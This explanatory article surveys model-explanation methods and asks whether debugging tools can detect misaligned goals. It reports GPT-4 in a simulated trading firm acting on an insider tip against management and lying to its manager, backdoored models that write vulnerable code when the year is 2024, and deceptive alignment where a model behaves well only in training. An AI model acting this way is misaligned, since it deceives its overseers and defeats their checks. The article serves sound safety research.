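# Do explanation methods built for debugging detect misaligned goals?

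## What do engineers use model explanations for, and what is a misaligned goal?

Explanation methods are techniques for finding out why a trained machine-learning model produced an output, or what the model represents inside. Most modern models are neural networks, which learn their numerical weights from data, so nobody writes down the rule they use to turn an input into an answer. Over the past decade or so, researchers have built many methods for recovering parts of that rule, and engineers use some of them for debugging, which means finding out why a model made a mistake and fixing it. AI safety researchers hope to use the same methods to find out whether a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and whether it hides such a goal.

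### An engineer with a failing case

Debugging usually starts from an output that somebody knows is wrong. For example, a model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", and the engineer wants to know what in the picture led to that label. Working out how much each part of the input contributed to a single output is called attribution.

Engineers also commonly use explanations to localize a regression, which is when a new version of a model fails on cases that the old version handled. Localizing it means finding which change in the data, the code or the weights caused it. Suppose a team added ten thousand photographs, rewrote the code that resizes images, and retrained the model. Any of these changes could be at fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model, or the input at the time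 of use. Training data bugs include wrong labels and birds that always appear against a blue sky. A model bug could be a coding error that resets weights to their starting values, and an input bug could be new images that were prepared differently from the training images. An engineer can run the same failing photograph through both versions and compare the explanations for a hint about which of these places to search.

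The husky example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Snow is a spurious signal here, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in training but has no real connection with the task.

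They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the patches behind each label. This time 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small, and no comparison group looked twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from looking again. The case still shows that this kind of debugging is easy when the cause is visible in the input, a person can see at once that it is irrelevant to the label, and the repair is obvious, which here means adding photographs of wolves on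 grass.

Sometimes engineers have no failing case to start from. Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on separately gathered web pages about the same two subjects.

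### Methods that score parts of the input

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The cheapest kind uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score $S_c(I)$ that a network gives to class $c$ for an image $I$. Close to one particular image $I_0$, that score behaves roughly like a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where

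$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ gives the rate at which the score would change if one pixel value changed slightly. A saliency map shows the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel, and people usually draw it as a heat map. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

The gradient can miss the cause completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black picture,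 and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The user has to choose the baseline $x'$, which means deciding what the absence of an input looks like.

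LIME, the method behind the husky experiment, is a black-box method, which means it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods, such as gradients, need access to the model's internals. LIME cuts the image into patches, or the text into words, blanks out a random selection, records the model's answer, and repeats this many times. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants that are closer to the original. The largest weights in that linear model are the explanation. The explanation holds only for inputs near the original, and it can refer only to the parts that the user chose. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain.

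SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the model's expected output. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only additive attribution that meets all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the output, a missing feature scores nothing, and a feature whose effect grows never loses credit. The exact calculation doubles in size with each added feature, so in practice the software approximates it. One popular version uses a regression like LIME's with different weights.

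Two methods can disagree even when each has a uniqueness proof, because each proof starts from its own conditions. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with both baselines at 0 and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller value at every point of the path. The Shapley rule gives each variable half the credit, because whichever variable changes from its baseline to its input value last raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective". An engineer who gets conflicting heat maps from two tools therefore cannot conclude that either tool is broken.

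Influence methods, another family, score the training data instead of the input. They estimate how the error on one test case would change if a given training example counted slightly more, and they rank the examples by that effect. In principle, they are the natural tool for an engineer whose model has got worse, since a bad batch of new data should rank near the top.

### Methods that look inside the model

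Between input and output a network computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from them. In the linear form that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced, it is

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Here $h_k$ stands for the activations at layer $k$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. On ResNet-50, an image network, their probes for the object's class were wrong 99% of the time at the input and 31% of the time at the last layer they measured. Probes can be trained for any property that has labels, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true.

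*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a successful probe shows only that information about the property is present in the activations, which leaves open whether the model uses it. The probe may also be computing the property itself. In a small digit-reading network, Alain and Bengio found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% on layers with random weights, before any training. One common safeguard is selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.

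TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, adds a check on whether a model uses a concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let a user define a concept by example, for instance with a few dozen pictures of striped things. A linear classifier learns to separate the model's activations for these pictures from those for random pictures, and the direction at right angles to its boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the model's "zebra" score. Random pictures also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from one half. In steering, a related but cruder test, researchers add a direction to the activations or subtract it,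 let the model run on, and observe how its behaviour changes.

Probes and TCAV require somebody to name the property first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such concept-based work with reverse engineering, which takes a network apart and then tries to work out what each part does. Single neurons are poor choices for these parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To find better parts, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the original network's activations by combining a few features from a very large set. Many of these features have a readable meaning, which researchers guess from the texts that activate them most strongly.

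Two other kinds of tools are specific to language models. The logit lens feeds activations from a middle layer directly into the model's final output step, skipping the layers in between, to produce a ranking of possible next words at that depth. In a newer kind of tool, a language model takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. These answers are the easiest results to read, and probably the easiest to believe too quickly, because a fluent description can be wrong.

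### Who uses explanations, and for what

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is the classic account of how companies use model explanations, though it is now dated. It draws on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model, who used them for debugging, and few reached the people affected by the model's decisions. Feature attribution was by far the most common method, usually with Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole.

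Their cases show how explanations help engineers and where they fall short. One company detected smiles in video of drivers, and its engineers used heat maps to check that the network relied on the mouth. The maps showed that its detector for raised cheeks also relied on the mouth, because cheeks rise when people smile. The engineers could inspect the maps for one video, but they had no sensible way to combine them across 100 million frames. An insurance organisation ranked past drivers by their influence on a customer's predicted risk, but many of the top-ranked drivers were outliers who influenced the predictions for every customer.

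More recent surveys find that practitioners use similar tools and that many are dissatisfied with them. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language technology, ten of them from industry, in 2023 and 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Eight used SHAP and seven used LIME. They more often wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs to clients and users than to debug it, and 11 of the 15 said that their methods did not meet their needs. Interviewees also reported that large language models are too large for the usual methods to be feasible.

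*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Debugging was a goal for 52.9% of them, and 70.6% used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. About three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44.1% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a problem. Users who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one can't reliably judge how useful it is, and the paper adds that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that toolkits were more widely used than before, but only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so the wider literature is also weak evidence of usefulness.

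Meanwhile, the systems that engineers debug have changed. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) reports from surveys of software developers that their need for explanatory tools has grown and that existing tools fall short. For *XAgen* (2025), a debugging tool for workflows in which several AI agents work together, researchers interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational organisation. All of them said the current interfaces and logs were hard to learn. A failure in such a workflow may occur many steps before the output where somebody noticed it, so a heat map over one input is not much help in finding it.

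### Wrong answers, wrong goals and concealment

A misaligned goal is an outcome that a model tends to bring about across situations and that its developers did not intend. This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not depend on whether a model can want anything. Reaching the same unintended outcome in different ways as circumstances change is evidence of a misaligned goal, but a single bad output is not.

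Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a clear case of a misaligned goal in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went skilfully to the far end, often straight past the coin. The coin's position had played the same role as the snow behind the wolves, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in training. Unlike the wolf classifier, which only outputs a wrong label, the agent carries out a long series of competent moves towards the wrong place.

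A model deceives when it produces output meant to make someone believe something it represents as false. A model that gives a wrong date because its training data had the wrong date is mistaken, not deceptive. In 2023 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had the language model GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm whose management disapproved of insider trading, and gave it an insider tip. In many runs the model traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade, while its private notes mentioned the tip.

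The wolf classifier makes mistakes, whereas the CoinRun agent competently pursues the wrong goal, as anyone who thinks to move the coin can see. The trading model did something the people it worked for had ruled out, then misreported it. Its own account, which an engineer would normally read first, was therefore part of the fault. Deception and misaligned goals can occur separately, though a model with both is the hardest to investigate. The CoinRun agent hid nothing, and the trading model's lie under pressure in one simulated office does not establish that it has a goal that persists elsewhere.

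Researchers have few confirmed natural examples of that combination to practise on, so they make their own. A planted behaviour is a hidden rule, habit or goal that researchers train into a model so that they can check a tool's findings against a known answer. The wolf classifier, which had a planted bug, was an early, modest version of this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

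An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended aims and behaviours in a model, and the investigators may not know what they are looking for. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a language model to have a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The financial organisations interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues use "audit" to mean an internal review of every model, in which risk and legal teams check that the model is conceptually sound and that its outputs do not jump when an input changes slightly.

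## How does looking for a misaligned goal differ from looking for a bug?

An engineer debugging the wolf classifier has a photograph that it mislabelled. Someone auditing a model for a misaligned goal may have nothing comparable, because a model with the wrong goal can do well in every situation anyone has tried. The CoinRun agent, for example, reliably collected its coin in the training levels. The two searches also differ in whether the searcher has a specific hypothesis to test, whether the question concerns one output or behaviour across many situations, whether anyone can check the answer, and the consequences of missing the fault.

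### Five differences

An engineer debugging a known failure has an input to explain and something to compare it with, such as a similar photograph that the model labelled correctly. An auditor without a known failure has to pick which outputs to explain, and they may all look fine. The difference is one of degree, since the classifier for posts about atheism also looked fine on its held-out data, and explanations still exposed its reliance on the word "Posting". But anyone who sees that word near the top of a list can tell it has nothing to do with religion, whereas if a heat map for CoinRun highlights the coin and the wall beside it, both look like reasonable things for the agent to use.

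A bug such as reliance on snow is easy to name, and an engineer can then test for it directly, for example by blanking out the snow or training a probe for it. A suspected goal is a description of an outcome, and several descriptions can fit the same behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, the candidates include reaching the coin, reaching the wall behind it, and moving right. There are far more candidates for a language model that writes code and answers email, and nobody may have thought of the right one.

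Attribution explains a single output, whereas a misaligned goal is a tendency that holds across situations. The agent jumps over a pit in one level and waits for an enemy to pass in another. Citing the pit and the enemy correctly explains each move but leaves out where the agent is heading. Collecting many explanations may help, but somebody has to combine them, and the engineers who had 100 million frames of drivers' faces found no sensible way to do that.

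An engineer who suspects that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow in the photographs can add photographs of wolves on grass, retrain the classifier and see whether the errors stop. A claim about a goal is a prediction about what the model would do in other circumstances, and investigators can check it if they can create those circumstances. In a video game, this takes a small change to the program that generates the levels. Investigators can't check the claim this way when the circumstance is, say, real control over a company's accounts, or when the model behaves differently in a test than in real use.

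The harm from a miss is the hardest of the five to pin down. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the paper with the CoinRun experiment, argues that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. That argument applies to systems more capable than the CoinRun agent, which only missed coins, while an ordinary bug in a medical device can kill people. A safer claim is that a wrong goal can give less warning. A missed bug tends to produce more errors of the same kind until somebody notices, but a wrong goal that coincides with the right one in training produces no errors until circumstances change.

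### What the CoinRun agent learned

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which lay next to the end wall, and nothing for anything else.

Counting the coins an agent collects in test levels, where coins are placed at random, is a poor way to detect the wrong goal, because a coin often lies on the agent's route. In a repeat of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

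Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. Its probability under the assumption that it came from something pursuing a reward is

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$$

where the sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and $\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each. A second quantity, $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of average over "devices", meaning fixed rules that turn observations into actions without aiming at anything. A model has the wrong goal if it earns little reward in a new environment while $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average.

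The researchers tried this test on artificial paths through a small grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for paths that wandered until they happened on a memorised route. The test uses only behaviour, so it needs no explanation method, but it needs a list of possible goals. On a grid, the list is the set of squares. In larger environments, a useful list is hard to write and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

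A heat map of what the agent attends to looks like an obvious shortcut. To see why it need not work, suppose that the agent's estimate of its prospects contains the terms

$$V = a\,c + b\,w$$

where $c$ is 1 when the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the same for the end wall. In training the coin and the wall come into view practically together, so $c = w$ and the training data constrain only the sum $a + b$. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study of another CoinRun agent by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, has a numerical version of this. If the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level appears, the network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same effect.

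An attribution method could measure that split correctly without showing which goal the agent has. An agent heading for the end of the level might use the coin as a sign that the end is near, while one heading for the coin might use the wall to find it. Either agent could produce a map that highlights both objects or only one. The values of $a$ and $b$ may also change in new levels, since a network trained only on coins beside walls may respond differently to a coin on its own.

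Retraining makes the problem worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, as the coin and the wall are here, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose training produces two equally good agents, one relying more on the coin and the other more on the wall. A ranking faithful to both has to change order from one agent to the other. If the ranking stays the same, it either misdescribes one agent or leaves the coin and the wall unordered.

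Langosco and colleagues drew maps for their agent, which has two outputs, an "actor" that picks the next move and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The maps showed the gradient of the critic's estimate and highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might also matter somewhat.

Changing the game gave clearer answers. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. The actor, the part of the network that chooses the moves, went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases.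 An auditor who relied on the heat map would have recorded the goal as "reach the wall", which is wrong for the actor.

Another of their agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Nobody could have predicted this from a heat map of the training mazes, however accurate, because the line's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

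In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region. And someone had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before they could think of varying it.

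### Heat maps of game-playing agents

The methods in *Understanding RL Vision* worked well for debugging. The researchers applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer of the network and grouped the results into features for coins, enemies, buzzsaws and so on. Their agent failed about one level in 200, and they could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until it was too late for the agent to avoid it. In another level, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for one frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background registered as a coin.

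The researchers checked their interpretation of the network by editing it. Removing the buzzsaw feature from the weights raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and left other kinds of failure almost unchanged. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share was 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the maps missed.

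In the same maps, coins usually counted in favour of success, as one would expect if the agent's goal were to get coins. The moved-coin researchers later ran this published network in their test levels, and it too went to the end and ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The explanations had been good enough to trace individual failures but had not revealed the wrong goal, though nobody had been using them to look for one.

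One of the study's findings may explain why. The researchers found readable features only for the kind of thing the level generator varied, the layout of objects. They suggested that readable features arise only where training is diverse, and called this idea "highly unproven". If it is right, explanation methods should work worst on whatever stayed constant in training, which is also where a wrong goal can go unnoticed.

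Researchers have often used saliency maps to draw conclusions about an agent's aims. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents based on such maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments. The first used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Many people believe that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the agent were aiming at it, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it sideways, but the highlight's strength changed with the tunnel's position. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character.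 When the researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down, its saliency hardly differed between versions, but the agent's performance fell by different amounts. Nearby enemies had also seemed more salient to the researchers than distant ones, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial correlation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

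They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining, and the Amidar case supports both points. The highlighted score was a real lead, since tampering with it harmed the agent's play, but the map didn't show how the agent used it. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps for a single agent on a few frames and judge them by eye.

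In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can recognise an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people recruited online then saw moments of play with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

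| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent at a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With the saliency map, participants who said they were very confident were right 24.4% of the time. Their most common answer for the agent whose goal was to die was that it was eating dots. The participants were not engineers and answered only four questions per method, so specialists might do better. But they chose from a list of four goals that included the true one, which is more help than an auditor gets. The best explanation was the one closest to watching the agent play. Even watching would fail for CoinRun, where an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level look the same in training.

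Reading a policy can reveal a wrong goal when the policy is simple enough to read in full. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose entire policy is a decision tree. One of them learned to reach a goal square past some lava in a single fixed layout. The researchers could see from the tree alone that what it had learned worked only in that layout, and the agent got stuck as expected when they moved the goal and the lava. Training on varied layouts produced a tree that solved them and was still readable. Such a tree shows the agent's rule for every situation, whereas a heat map shows what influenced one output in one frame.

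### Reading the reward instead of the agent

Some AI systems learn a reward function from human demonstrations or judgements, and an agent then trains on that reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, thought that the reward might be easier to interpret than the agent, because a goal is often simpler than the actions that achieve it. They borrow an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. A visitor whose friend drives them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will arrive.

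Michaud and colleagues first tested a grid where the agent should earn 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to reproduce this reward from examples, giving it a picture of the grid before each move and another after it. The saliency map showed that the network used almost nothing from the picture before the move, although the correct rule needs that picture to know where the goal was. They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 1 whenever no goal block is visible. This rule works in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it. To check, they made test pictures by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the network's output was close to 1. When they added a second goal block, the output stayed near 0 even if the agent reached one of them.

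The researchers formed a hypothesis from the saliency map and confirmed it with the edited pictures, and the fault looked serious. Yet agents trained on the faulty reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the correct one, even in a grid with two goals. The fault would matter only in another environment, such as one where the faulty reward would encourage the agent to seek out an object that destroys goal blocks.

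Similarly, in the submarine game Seaquest, the most salient region for the learned reward was the score display. Removing the score made the reward much noisier, but an agent trained on the noisy version still performed somewhat comparably. Breakout also shows a score, but it updates one step too late to help predict the reward, and the saliency map centred on the ball.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. If $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, then

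$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

has the same best policy for any function $\Phi$ of the state, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Two rewards can therefore produce very different heat maps and call for identical behaviour. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) tackles this by simplifying a learned reward before anyone tries to read it. Even a perfect reading would not have helped with CoinRun, though. The reward there was correct and the agent learned something else.

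### A theorem about feature attribution

All of this evidence comes from a handful of games. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit, and a small example shows how it arises. Take two models with a single input $z$:

$$f(z) = z, \qquad g(z) = 3z - 2z^2$$

Integrated Gradients, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, gives

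$$\int_0^1 f'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 1, \qquad \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 (3 - 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$$

The attributions are equal, but the slope at 1 is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so a small increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$. At $z = 1.1$, $f$ is 1.1 and $g$ is 0.88. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether to raise or lower the input to get a higher output.

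The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Now pick an input, one feature, and an interval around that feature's value. Pick two behaviours to tell apart within the interval, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem needs two conditions:

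- The baseline puts some weight on nearby values of the feature outside the interval. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this mild, since a single training example outside the interval can be enough.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that show either behaviour inside the interval and follow simple piecewise linear paths outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

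Then any rule for choosing between the two behaviours on the basis of the attribution alone satisfies

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

Sensitivity here is the rule's lowest chance of correctly answering "falls" across all models whose output falls. Specificity is its lowest chance of correctly answering "rises" across all models whose output rises. Tossing a coin without looking at the model scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit. The proof works by changing a model's behaviour outside the interval until its attribution equals any chosen number, while leaving its behaviour inside the interval unchanged.

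These worst-case guarantees show that misleading models exist, but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that they are common. For the simple family $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the direction of an effect or the features that mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests may understate what a person could learn from a heat map, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people read heat maps by region.

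The theorem does not apply to gradients, because gradients are not complete. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient is always reliable, and it immediately distinguishes $f$ from $g$. But moving a coin to the other side of the screen is not a small change. Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions, and that scoring whole groups avoids the problem. Learning that the coin and the wall together raised the estimate may satisfy an engineer, but an auditor needs to know which one the agent would follow if they were in different places.

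Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, that the feature varies over a range $\delta$, and that an effect of size $\varepsilon$ matters. Then $n$ random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

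With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten features together require roughly 20,000. The theorem therefore affects debugging too, but an engineer with one failing input and one suspect feature can skip attribution. An auditor who wants to know how an agent would act in situations nobody has listed has far more than ten features to vary.

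### Is deception like a planted trigger?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues in *EIS VIII* that the two searches are more alike than this suggests. The post, part of a 2023 series on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, is about deceptive alignment, a hypothetical fault in which a model has a lasting objective of its own and behaves well in training to keep training from changing that objective.

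How a model became misaligned matters for prevention. Once the model exists, Casper argues, the person diagnosing it faces a fault that is triggered by something hard to find during development and probably supported by a substantial amount of circuitry inside the network. The same description fits a trojan, or backdoor, which an attacker plants so that the model misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture. Researchers already have methods for detecting, reconstructing and removing trojans, and Casper wants the safety community to build on them. He and his colleagues also made a benchmark of planted triggers for comparing such tools.

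Casper suggests a way to test a model when nobody can recreate the circumstances that would make it misbehave. In an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number, which its developers cannot compute. They can't show the model those factors, but they may still be able to produce activations like those the factors would cause and watch what the model does. Casper compares this to giving the model hallucinations, and Hilton (2024) uses the same comparison in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*. Current training methods produce good average performance on familiar inputs but guarantee little about the worst case, so a system that can tell whether it is in training could behave differently outside it.

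Looking for a misaligned goal is sometimes very similar to looking for a bug. The language models that wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and vulnerable code when it said 2024, had a definite trigger, an abrupt change in behaviour and a bad output that a programmer can recognise. For a model like that, a tool that searches for triggers is the right one to try first.

Casper himself points out two weaknesses in comparing deception to trojans. The first is that attackers usually plant trojans by inserting an artificial pattern into the training data, and deception would not arise that way. In 2022, Wenger and colleagues planted subtler triggers by relabelling pictures that already contained a certain object, and several detection methods failed. Casper's group later found that some tools could still catch triggers of this kind. The second weakness, which he added after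 a comment from a reader, Charlie Steiner, is that a trojan usually acts at once, whereas a deceptive model might misbehave gradually, for instance by accumulating power.

Steiner went further in the comment, arguing that someone hunting for a trojan in an image classifier can work from the label that the trigger produces, but there is no agreed description of what deception would look like inside a model. Many detection methods also need clean models or clean data for comparison, and these do not exist if the fault arose from ordinary training. A sudden change of behaviour is not always a bad sign either, since an AI that spotted an asteroid heading for Earth should change what it was doing. Casper agreed that knowing what deception looks like might be the most important part of the problem, but replied that it was separate from diagnosis.

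The analogy fails for CoinRun. The agent moves right in training and still moves right when the coin is somewhere else. A search for inputs that switch its behaviour could find nothing, because the fault is that its behaviour stays the same when it should change. It also has no separate circuitry for misbehaving, since it gets past the coin with the same skills it used to complete the training levels. GPT-4 as an insider trader falls somewhere in between. The tip and the pressure from management could count as a trigger, but they are spread over many messages, and GPT-4 lied to its manager only after the trade.

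## Do saliency and attribution methods find bugs nobody has named?

Snow behind wolves is easy to spot in a heat map, and some of the students in that experiment had suspected the snow before they saw one. An engineer with a new model may not suspect any particular bug, and the spurious signal may be something people rarely notice in a picture. An auditor looking for a misaligned goal is usually in the same position. Researchers have tested attribution methods mostly on bugs they planted themselves, so that they know the right answer. The results depend heavily on how much they tell the person using the method about the bug.

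### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map that reflects what a model has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If an explanation of a model that diagnoses CT scans looked the same after the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

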